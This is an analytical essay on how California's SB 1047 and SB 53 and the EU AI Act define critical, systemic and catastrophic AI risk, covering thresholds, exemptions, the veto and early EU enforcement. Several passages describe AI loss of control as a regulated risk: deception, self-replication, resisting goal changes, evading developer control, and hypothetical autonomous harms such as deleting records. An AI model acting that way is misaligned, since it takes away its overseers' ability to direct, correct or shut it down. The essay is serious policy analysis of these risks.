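The California Chamber of Commerce called the exemption a "perpetual catch-22" because a developer had to test a model to qualify but could not train it until it qualified. This was partly wrong, because a developer without the exemption could still train its model after taking the required precautions, such as writing a safety plan, and could seek the exemption again after training. But the Chamber was right that claiming the exemption before training meant predicting the abilities of a model that did not yet exist. The June 5 draft eased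 the standard to "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean full certainty.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on June 18, proposed removing the exemption. It argued that because the bill assumed models above a certain size are inherently risky, exempting some of them made little sense. Some people sympathetic to the bill regretted the change. An essay titled *Thoughts on SB 1047* argues that it made the bill more costly without improving safety. Mowshowitz had valued the exemption as a low-cost way to exclude models behind the leading edge.

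The committee's amendments also dropped "hazardous capability" and based the whole bill on the risk of "causing or enabling a critical harm". Under the amended bill, a developer could not have avoided the duties by showing that its large model was harmless, although the duties would have been easier to meet for a harmless model.

### The final list of harms

The enrolled version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which went to the governor, lists four kinds of critical harm. A harm qualifies only if a covered model, or a derivative of one, caused or "materially enabled" it.

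1. Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties.
2. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and a model either conducts the attacks or gives precise instructions for them.
3. A model acting with limited human oversight causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, through conduct that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it.
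4. "Other grave harms to public safety and security that are of comparable severity" occur.

The bill does not define "mass casualties", which might mean ten people or a thousand, and "casualties" often includes the injured as well as the dead. The $500 million damage threshold is much clearer, and the bill adjusted it for inflation from 2026. But the weapons clause has no damage threshold, so it would not cover a radiological device that contaminated a port and caused $5 billion in losses without hurting anyone.

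Before June 2024, the clauses on cyberattacks and autonomous conduct had the opposite gap, because they covered only damage of $500 million or more. An attack on a water system that killed 2,000 people but did $50 million of damage would have qualified only under the closing clause, unless a court assigned the deaths a monetary value. The committee then added mass casualties to both clauses.

The clause on autonomous conduct changed the most. In February it covered any violation of the Penal Code. In June the committee limited it to serious or violent felonies, and the final version covers crimes that require a guilty state of mind or gross negligence, including aiding someone else's crime. A court would have had to imagine a person doing what the model did. If a model deleted hospital records to free up storage, for example, a saboteur who did the same would have committed a crime, but a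 technician who did it by mistake might not have. The June 5 draft specified a human "with the necessary mental state", but the final text omits those words, so it is unclear which of the two people the court should imagine.

### How the last clause reopened the list

The first three clauses name fairly specific dangers that a developer can test for. The fourth covers unlisted dangers, so a developer could test for everything in the first three and still miss something. It resembles the words "such as" in the federal order but is narrower, because it leaves open only the kind of danger, while the order also left open the size. The drafters also tightened the clause, which referred to "other threats" in February and requires "grave harms" in the final version.

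The required severity is less certain than it looks, because the listed harms range from a weapon that causes mass casualties to a cyberattack that causes $500 million of damage and injures nobody. A developer could argue that "comparable severity" means many deaths, and a prosecutor could reply that $500 million of damage is enough.

Suppose a model could help someone spread a crop disease that would destroy $2 billion of wheat without making anyone ill. This would not meet the weapons clause, which requires mass casualties, or the cyberattack clause. It would meet the fourth clause only if losing a harvest is a harm to "public safety and security". Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as limited to things like those already listed. But the bill says the other harms must be alike in severity, so a court might not have required them to be alike in kind.

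The open clause is well justified, because the bill was meant for models more capable than any that existed, and a closed list written in 2024 would have missed any harm its drafters failed to imagine. However, the clause would also have left developers unable to know whether they had checked for every harm it covered.

### Comparing a model with what is already available

SB 1047 addressed whether a model adds any danger to what people can already do, a question the federal order had mostly ignored. The February version compared the model with a world where nobody had access to a covered model. Under that comparison, the tenth model able to explain a weapon would count as hazardous even if the other nine explained it equally well. The June 5 draft added exempt models to the baseline, which Mowshowitz welcomed as the right comparison.

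The committee pointed out that if an autonomous robot went on a stabbing spree, its maker could argue that the robot had no hazardous capability, because anyone can pick up a knife. Wiener and the bill's sponsors said they had meant to exempt only information that people could easily find elsewhere.

The final text therefore excludes harms from information that an "ordinary person" could reasonably find in public without using a covered model. If a trained chemist could find a fact in a specialist archive but an ordinary person could not, the exclusion would not cover harm from a model that found and explained it. The exclusion also applies only to information. If a model carried out a cyberattack itself, its developer could not invoke the exclusion by arguing that an existing hacking program would have worked just as well, although it could still deny that the model "materially enabled"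 the harm.

### Duties and penalties tied to the term

The bill would have required developers to protect a covered model against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol before training it. Developers would also have had to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing critical harm and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report incidents that increased the risk of critical harm.

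The bill's strictest rule banned developers from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* says the bill required only reasonable care, the ordinary common-law standard. That is true of most of the duties, but the ban does not mention reasonable care. Under a literal reading, a careful developer that misjudged the risk could still have violated it.

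The wording therefore mattered more than it would in a reporting law, where a company unsure what a term means can report too much and lose little. Under SB 1047, the developer of the model that could help spread crop disease would have had to decide whether it could sell its product.

The attorney general could have sought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model just above the bill's cost threshold, the maximum fines would have been about $10 million and $30 million. The violation had to have caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, but the harm did not have to be "critical". A single death caused by a developer's breach of its duties could have been enough. The attorney general could also have asked a court for damages or an order to stop.

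One provision also applied the term beyond covered models. It protected employees who reported that an AI model of any size posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law.

### How companies and supporters read the bill

The open-source community objected most to the shutdown rule and to making developers responsible for other people's changes to their models. The Chamber of Commerce argued that developers might be liable for "downstream uses over which they have no control". The committee responded by limiting the shutdown duty to models and copies that the developer controlled, so developers would not have had to shut down copies that others had downloaded.

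Under the committee's version, the original developer remained responsible for modified copies of a model until someone else fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range of modifications. According to leaked figures, which the committee treated with caution, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI claimed that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, about one 65-millionth as many, could begin to change a model's behaviour.

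The bill's supporters answered on their website, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, that a developer could release a covered model openly if tests gave it reasonable grounds to believe the model lacked highly hazardous capabilities. This would have helped developers whose models never had those capabilities, but it offers little to a developer whose model has them and relies on safeguards, since anyone with the weights might be able to remove them cheaply.

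The final text adds a $10 million cost floor for fine-tuning, which seems to have introduced a drafting error. It defines one type of "covered model derivative" as a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. On a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $5,000 is not a derivative. The drafters probably meant the opposite, because the committee's concern was cheap modifications.

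Wiener made larger changes in August in response to industry advice, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia article. He removed a proposed state regulator, the Frontier Model Division. By the final version, the safety protocol no longer had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a dangerous model. Instead, it had to set out protections that would satisfy the duty of reasonable care, which depends more on how the developer behaves than on how the model turns out. The final version also added "materially" before "enabled", which made it easier to dismiss trivial contributions to a harm.

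These changes persuaded some critics. Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs but still found some aspects "concerning or ambiguous", as West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reports. OpenAI remained opposed, according to Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024). Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also criticised the bill. Elon Musk supported it, while Congresswoman Nancy Pelosi criticised it, as JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) notes.

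Some supporters complained that the June amendment had weakened the bill by restricting it to the largest and best-funded models, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. Wiener defended the cost floor because it would exempt most small startups. *Thoughts on SB 1047* describes the harm threshold as somewhat too low, but not a terrible choice.

### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill selected models. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive ones, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" if a large system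 performed them.

In his veto message, Newsom did not mention the bill's definition of critical harm or object to its $500 million figure, its failure to define "mass casualties" or its clause on other grave harms. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

Governor Newsom was right to complain that the bill overlooked small models. SB 1047 would not have covered a small model that is very good at predicting how to make a virus more dangerous because, unlike the federal order, it had no lower threshold for biological models. Restoring the May performance test would not have helped, because it measured general ability. But this gap is a better argument for adding dangerous small models to the bill than for leaving large ones unregulated.

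The complaint about basic functions is weaker. A company using a large model to write emails would still have needed a safety protocol and an audit, which is a real burden. But the same model might also be able to plan a cyberattack, and its developer cannot assume that every customer will use it only for emails. Newsom suggested evaluating a system's "actual risks" regardless of its size, but using risk to decide which models a law covers would again be circular.

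Wiener called the veto a "setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill*. Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the safeguards mostly amounted to "have a policy at all, tell us what it is and then follow it". That describes the safety protocol well but understates the ban on release.

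When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that several academics, including the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, would lead an analysis of the risks and capabilities of frontier models. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations.

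## "Systemic risk" in the European Union's AI Act, 2024 to 2026

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, while California's legislators were still amending SB 1047. The Act imposes its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Capability and training compute mostly determine which models belong to this category, despite its name. Risk also matters when a company argues that its model should be exempt, and companies in the category must assess and reduce systemic risks.

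### From general-purpose models to the most advanced ones

A "general-purpose AI model" is roughly what other laws call a foundation model. The Act's definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, require "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of tasks. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, even if its training used 10^24 operations. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

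This first layer excludes the hypothetical small virus-prediction model described earlier, which was trained with 5 × 10^22 operations, generates no language, and does one kind of task. Annex XIII of the Act lists biological sequences among the types of input and output that can count towards classifying a model as a systemic risk, but the Commission can classify only general-purpose models. The EU therefore has the same gap that Governor Newsom criticized in California's bill.

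The second layer is "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as abilities at least equal to those of "the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The Commission's guidelines confirm that this standard is relative and should rise as models improve. Neither the Act nor the guidelines specify how many models count as "the most advanced" or how far behind the leader a model can be.

A relative standard works well for finding models that regulators have little experience with, but it measures danger poorly. If a model released in 2025 could help an amateur make a nerve agent, its instructions would still work in 2028, even if the model had fallen far behind the best ones by then.

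### What counts as a systemic risk

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". It must also be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning through the many companies that build products on a model.

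The list of harms is much broader than the one in the US order of 2023, which covered security, the economy, and public health or safety. "Fundamental rights" includes privacy and freedom from discrimination, and almost any large harm could be said to affect "society as a whole". The definition is limited mainly by its other clauses. If a bank's small credit-scoring program discriminates against women, the harm is grave, but it does not depend on the capabilities of the most advanced models. If a leading model has the same bias and 5,000 companies use it to sort job applications, the harm could spread across the value chain. It is less clear whether that harm is "specific to" high-impact capabilities, since weaker models can be biased too.

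The Act also defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, neither of which the US order mentioned. But the Act sets no minimum for either, so a provider (the Act's term for a company that develops a model and puts it on the market) still cannot tell from the text how likely or how severe a harm must be.

### The presumption at 10^25 operations

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. This presumption was in the original Act and remains in the text as amended to July 27, 2026, shown on the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

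The Act's threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the figure in American law. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chip time for 10^26 operations costs $70 million, so 10^25 would cost about $7 million. The count includes operations used to generate artificial training data, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which gives the Act's reasons for using compute.

A model that crosses the threshold is in the category unless its provider rebuts the presumption, but a model below the threshold can also qualify. If a company used 8 × 10^24 operations to train a model as good as the leading ones, the model would have high-impact capabilities and would meet the first condition of Article 51 directly. However, the company might not have to notify the Commission. Until the Commission adds other triggers, its guidelines recognise only compute-based ones, so officials would probably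 have to discover the model themselves.

The Commission can designate a general-purpose AI model as posing systemic risk based on criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, test results, autonomy, access to tools, and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an outside study published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines this last criterion.

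The reference to reach is hard to reconcile with the rest of the definition of systemic risk. Recital 111 treats a significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, whereas Article 3(65) makes every systemic risk specific to those capabilities. A widely used model without high-impact capabilities could therefore qualify for designation under Annex XIII while posing no risk that meets the definition. Its provider would have a decent argument against the designation in court.

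A panel of independent scientists can also prompt a designation. The European Commission's *Article 90* page says that the panel may send a "qualified alert", with reasons, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The panel can do this if it suspects that a model meets the conditions of Article 51 or poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The second ground lets the scientists report a danger without first establishing whether the model is among the most advanced.

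### How a provider can rebut the presumption

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate the model's total training compute before the main training run starts, report it to two significant figures and explain how they made the estimate.

With the notification, a provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The European Commission's *Article 52* page describes the procedure, and the guidelines describe two lines of argument.

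First, the provider can try to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. It should submit test scores, or forecasts if training has not finished, and the Commission strongly advises it to describe the model's design and data too. The burden of proof is on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A company whose model is well behind the leaders would have a good chance if it used 1.2 × 10^25 operations for training, but at 3 × 10^26 it would have to explain why the model was not more capable.

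Alternatively, the provider can accept that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it presents no systemic risks. Safeguards don't support this argument, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks and that its provider must keep assessing them, although the safeguards count towards meeting that duty. The "even if" clause in the US order had the same effect.

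The earlier example of a large model trained without biology data shows how difficult the second argument is. The model is presumably useless for biological weapons, but its developer would have to rule out every other systemic risk, including cyberattacks, which a model that writes excellent software may be good at. It is also unclear whether the missing training data counts as a characteristic of the model or as a safeguard. The guidelines list data curation among the facts relevant to capabilities, which favours the developer.

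This procedure avoids the main weakness of the exemption in early versions of SB 1047, which would have let developers decide for themselves whether they qualified. Here the Commission decides, and the provider's duties continue in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, who must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition.

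A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Article 52 does not give this option to a provider whose model entered the category through its compute. That model may stop being among the most advanced as newer models overtake it, but its provider has no obvious way to remove it from the category.

### Changing the number

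The threshold will become outdated for the same reasons as other compute thresholds. Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend it, and to add benchmarks and other indicators, "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the governments of the member states object. In a set of questions and answers, the Commission says it could raise or lower the figure or introduce additional thresholds.

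The AI Act's threshold is more flexible than SB 1047's cost floor, which only the legislature could have changed. The Act also states the threshold's purpose, as Arnold and Bernardo recommended that American legislatures do. But that purpose is to single out the most advanced models, which would favour raising the threshold as training runs grow. A regulator more worried about danger than novelty might want to lower it as algorithms improve.

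### The Code of Practice and its four specified risks

Article 55, reproduced on Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* page, gives providers of models with systemic risk four main duties: to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. These duties would be hard to carry out using only the Act's definition of systemic risk, because a company cannot test a model for harm to "society as a whole".

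The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published on July 10, 2025, turns the definition into something that a company can work with. Signing it is voluntary, and companies can show that they comply with the Act in other ways. Only one of its three chapters, the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), concerns systemic risk. Under this chapter, signatories must always assess four "specified" risks:

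- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk covers attacks and accidents. It includes making weapons significantly easier for malicious people to obtain or significantly more harmful.
- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The chapter gives deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals as possible causes.
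- Cyber offence covers large and sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation means using a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make important decisions.

Three of these risks correspond to examples in the US order, but the Code's wording on loss of control is better because it makes clear that people lose control of the model, which the order left ambiguous. The fourth risk resembles a disinformation example that was in Anderljung and colleagues' 2023 paper but that the White House left out.

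Providers must also look for systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights that are not on this list, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They start with broad types of risk from an appendix. Its examples include major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Providers then check each risk against the three parts of the Act's definition: whether it is specific to high-impact capabilities, could significantly affect the EU market, and could spread through the value chain. The chapter adds features that make a risk more likely to be systemic, such as harm that develops quickly or is hard to reverse. Providers also consider possible sources of risk, including what the model can do, how it tends to behave, and what tools it can use.

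A provider of a leading model used to sort job applications would therefore have to consider discrimination as a possible systemic risk. It could then conclude that the problem isn't specific to advanced models and end its assessment of discrimination there. But it must assess cyber offence in full, however unlikely it thinks an attack is.

### Acceptable risk without a casualty figure

Under the Code, each provider writes its own criteria for when a risk is acceptable and justifies them to the AI Office. The Code sets no threshold for deaths or money comparable to SB 1047's figure of $500 million in damage.

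For the four specified risks, these criteria must include measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier the model has not reached. A provider might set one tier at a model that can answer questions about pathogens as well as a graduate student can, and the next at a model that can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. Before deciding the risk is acceptable, the provider must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that may fail. For other systemic risks, it can use different criteria if tiers don't suit them.

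If the risk is not acceptable, the provider must reduce it and assess it again before going ahead. That may mean adding safeguards, restricting access, or delaying or withdrawing the model. In practice this resembles the ban on release in SB 1047, except that the company itself decides how much risk is acceptable.

Capability tiers are easier to apply than a casualty figure. A company can test whether its model finds security holes, but it can only guess how many people an attack using them would kill. However, two companies can set different tiers for the same danger and both comply, provided the AI Office finds each justification adequate. The Code reduces this freedom a little by asking signatories to use state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. It also requires tests by independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe to one already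 assessed or the provider cannot find a suitable evaluator.

### The dispute over narrowing the list

The drafts of late 2024 included large-scale discrimination among the risks that every provider of a model with systemic risk would have to assess. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, moved it to a second list of risks for providers to consider. Civil-society groups and academics objected that the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, and that a voluntary code should not demote part of a law that EU legislators had agreed on.

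The best argument for the narrower list is that the same definition requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and small, old models discriminate too. Discrimination also often depends on how a company uses a model, such as which applicants it ranks and whether a person checks the results. The Safety and Security Chapter applies to models rather than complete AI systems, and other parts of the Act regulate systems used for purposes such as hiring.

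That last point has become weaker because the EU has since postponed the rules for most high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Until then, a company that leaves discrimination to the rules on hiring systems is relying on rules that do not yet apply. The critics also have a good answer on specificity, which is that bias in a leading model can affect thousands of products at once, while bias in an old model affects the customers of one product. The clause on the value chain describes harm that spreads this way.

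The final Code is a compromise in which providers must look for risks to fundamental rights but need not treat any particular one as systemic. The Code also can't change the Act, so if a court decided that discrimination by a leading model was a systemic risk, a provider that had not assessed it could be in breach of Article 55 even if it had signed the Code. When enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission still used broad language, saying that providers of the most advanced models must address the four specified risks and "threats to fundamental rights".

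Some companies complained that the Code was already too broad. The trade publication PPC Land reported that Meta refused to sign it in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta's models are still subject to the Act, and the European Commission, on its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page, asks companies that haven't signed the Code to report how they intend to comply.

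OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral are among the companies that signed the whole Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, the one chapter that deals with systemic risk, and criticised the copyright rules in particular. Its partial refusal is therefore poor evidence that the Code treats systemic risk too broadly.

### "Serious incident" is a different kind of term

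A "serious incident" in the Act's reporting rule is an event that has already had consequences, whereas "serious risk" in the US order described tasks that could cause harm.

Article 3(49) defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, so the threshold is far lower than "systemic" suggests. If a chatbot built on a leading model gives a patient the wrong dose of a drug and the patient dies, that is a serious incident, although it may reveal no systemic risk. There can also be strong evidence of systemic risk before any serious incident occurs, such as a laboratory test showing that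 a model can design a new pathogen.

The definition also refers to AI systems, while Article 55 places the reporting duty on providers of models, who may not know what went wrong in another company's product. The Code therefore requires a report when the provider knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that its model contributed to the harm. The Code's reporting deadlines run from the time the provider learns of its model's involvement.

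| Event | In the Act's definition? | First report due under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the loss of model weights | Not listed separately | 5 days |
| Death of a person | Yes | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | Yes | 15 days |

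The second row matters because stealing a model's weights may not immediately harm anyone. On the Act's wording alone, a provider could argue that it need not report the theft until someone uses the stolen model.

Official guidance on the term is incomplete. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on serious incidents in September 2025, but it covers only the separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes general-purpose models with systemic risk.

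### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2, 2027 to comply. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure is the limit, which means the percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million.

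The staff for this work is small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported days before the powers took effect that the evaluation unit had 36 people. The unit can call on the 60-member scientific panel and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

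The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, says that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Mondaq describes one set of requests about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and another about copyright and summaries of training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

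By October 11 the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Arab 48 says the replies were about safety and security, but Mondaq gives the same number for the requests about training data, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer questions about systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the EU had enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control.

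Requests for information are an early step and don't imply that a company has broken the law. None of these accounts of the first months describes a decision to designate a model, accept a rebuttal or penalise a provider over systemic risk. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models in the category, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The list would show which models the Commission places among "the most advanced", and any rebuttals it accepted would show how far behind the leaders a model has to be to stay out of the category.

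## "Catastrophic risk" in California, New York and Illinois law, 2025 to 2026

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and the new law took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country. SB 53 drops SB 1047's minimum training cost and uses "catastrophic risk" where SB 1047 used "critical harm". The term mostly determines what developers must assess, publish and report, because SB 53 does not ban the release of dangerous models.

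### Compute determines coverage

SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The definition doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is, so it would cover the hypothetical large model that knows no biology but not the small one that predicts how to make viruses more dangerous. The legislature recognized this gap, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose "significant catastrophic risk" in the future and may then need further legislation.

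Most of the duties apply to "large" frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and what they do about that risk. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

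Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses. But they too must report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The penalty clause, which allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, covers only large developers. If a frontier developer with $200 million in revenue hid an incident, it would break the law without risking that fine.

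A large developer could publish an assessment concluding that its new model poses a catastrophic risk and release the model the same day, if its own framework allowed this. SB 1047 would have required the developer to decide whether the risk was unreasonable before releasing the model.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier developer, by building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model, will "materially contribute" to a harm of a certain size. The harm must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cost more than $1 billion in damaged or lost property. It must also arise from a single incident that involves a frontier model doing one of the following:

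1. providing expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
3. evading the control of its developer or user.

This list is closed, unlike those in the federal order of 2023, which used the words "such as", and SB 1047, which included "other grave harms". A developer that has checked for everything on the list therefore has nothing else to check for, but some very large harms fall outside the definition. For example, if a model acting alone recklessly caused a fire that killed 80 people, the closest human crime might be manslaughter, which is not on the list.

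The definition is wider than SB 1047's in other respects. Its weapons clause no longer requires mass casualties, so a radiological device that contaminated a port without hurting anyone would count if it did more than $1 billion of damage. The third item also specifies that the model itself must evade control, which the federal order left ambiguous.

A "foreseeable" risk is presumably one that a reasonable developer would have anticipated, although SB 53 does not specify who has to foresee it. "Materially contribute" means that the model need not be the main cause. For example, when a model solves one problem for trained chemists making a nerve agent, its contribution is probably material if they had been stuck for a year, but probably not if they would have solved the problem themselves within hours. SB 53 gives no test for the cases in between.

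### The listed conduct is an extra condition

As the definition is worded, a catastrophic risk requires both harm of a certain size and listed conduct by the model, because the harm has to arise from an incident involving that conduct. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September 11 hearing, supports this reading. After giving the figures for deaths and damage, it states that "such harm must arise from a single incident" involving the listed conduct.

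SB 53's reporting requirements also suggest that evading control is a catastrophic risk only if it threatens enough harm. Developers must separately report any loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and this category would be mostly redundant if evading control always counted as a catastrophic risk.

Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* sets out the definition with the listed conduct in its proper place. But its commentary says that both laws set high thresholds and define the term "to also include additional model behaviors, such as evading developer control". A reader who relied on the commentary would wrongly think that such behaviour alone meets the definition. The table shows how much difference this makes.

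| Foreseeable outcome | Listed conduct as an extra condition | Listed conduct as a separate route |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a nerve agent that kills 200 people | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| A model misreads an instrument and a plane crashes, killing 180 people | Not catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| A model acting alone steals $50 | Not catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| A model evades its user's control and deletes $10,000 worth of files | Not catastrophic | Catastrophic |

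The first column gives the answers under the law. The legal definition doesn't cover the plane crash, which many people would call a catastrophe, because misreading an instrument is neither an attack nor an escape from control.

A lawyer could argue that the words "arising from a single incident" limit only property damage, because they come immediately after the clause on property. Any 51 deaths would then count, including deaths caused by bad medical advice over several years. The committee's analysis is against this reading, and the legislature had no obvious reason to require a single incident for property damage but not for deaths.

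Gluck's summary also departs from the statute in smaller ways. It gives the thresholds as "50+" people and "at least" $1 billion, but the law requires more than 50 people or more than $1 billion. It describes the autonomous conduct as anything that would "constitute a crime", which would include arson and manslaughter. It also counts loss of control that causes only property loss as a reportable incident, as an earlier draft of the law did. A company that followed the summary would assess and report slightly more than the law requires, so these errors are fairly harmless.

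Anthropic's letter supporting the bill, which the committee quotes, describes catastrophic risks as ones that "could foreseeably and materially contribute" to mass casualties or large losses. This keeps the requirement that the contribution be material but drops the requirement that the risk be material. Almost any advanced model could contribute to a disaster, so the word "could" makes the category much larger.

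### How probable a "material" risk must be

Suppose a developer estimates a 1% chance that its model will help someone carry out a chemical attack that kills 60 people. The expected number of deaths is 0.6. Suppose the model is also almost certain to help with a smaller attack that would kill 40 people and injure nobody else. That is about 40 expected deaths, or 67 times as many. The first risk might count as catastrophic, but the second can't, because the smaller attack would not kill or injure more than 50 people.

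Whether a low-probability risk counts as catastrophic under SB 53 depends on the word "material", and the law sets no minimum probability. In ordinary legal use, "material" means something like "large enough to matter". One possible guide is American securities law, where the materiality of a possible event depends on both its probability and its size. A court that borrowed this approach might treat a 1% chance of 60 deaths as immaterial and a 1% chance of a million deaths as plainly material. A court could instead decide that the legislature had already accounted for size by setting the threshold at 50 people, and consider only probability.

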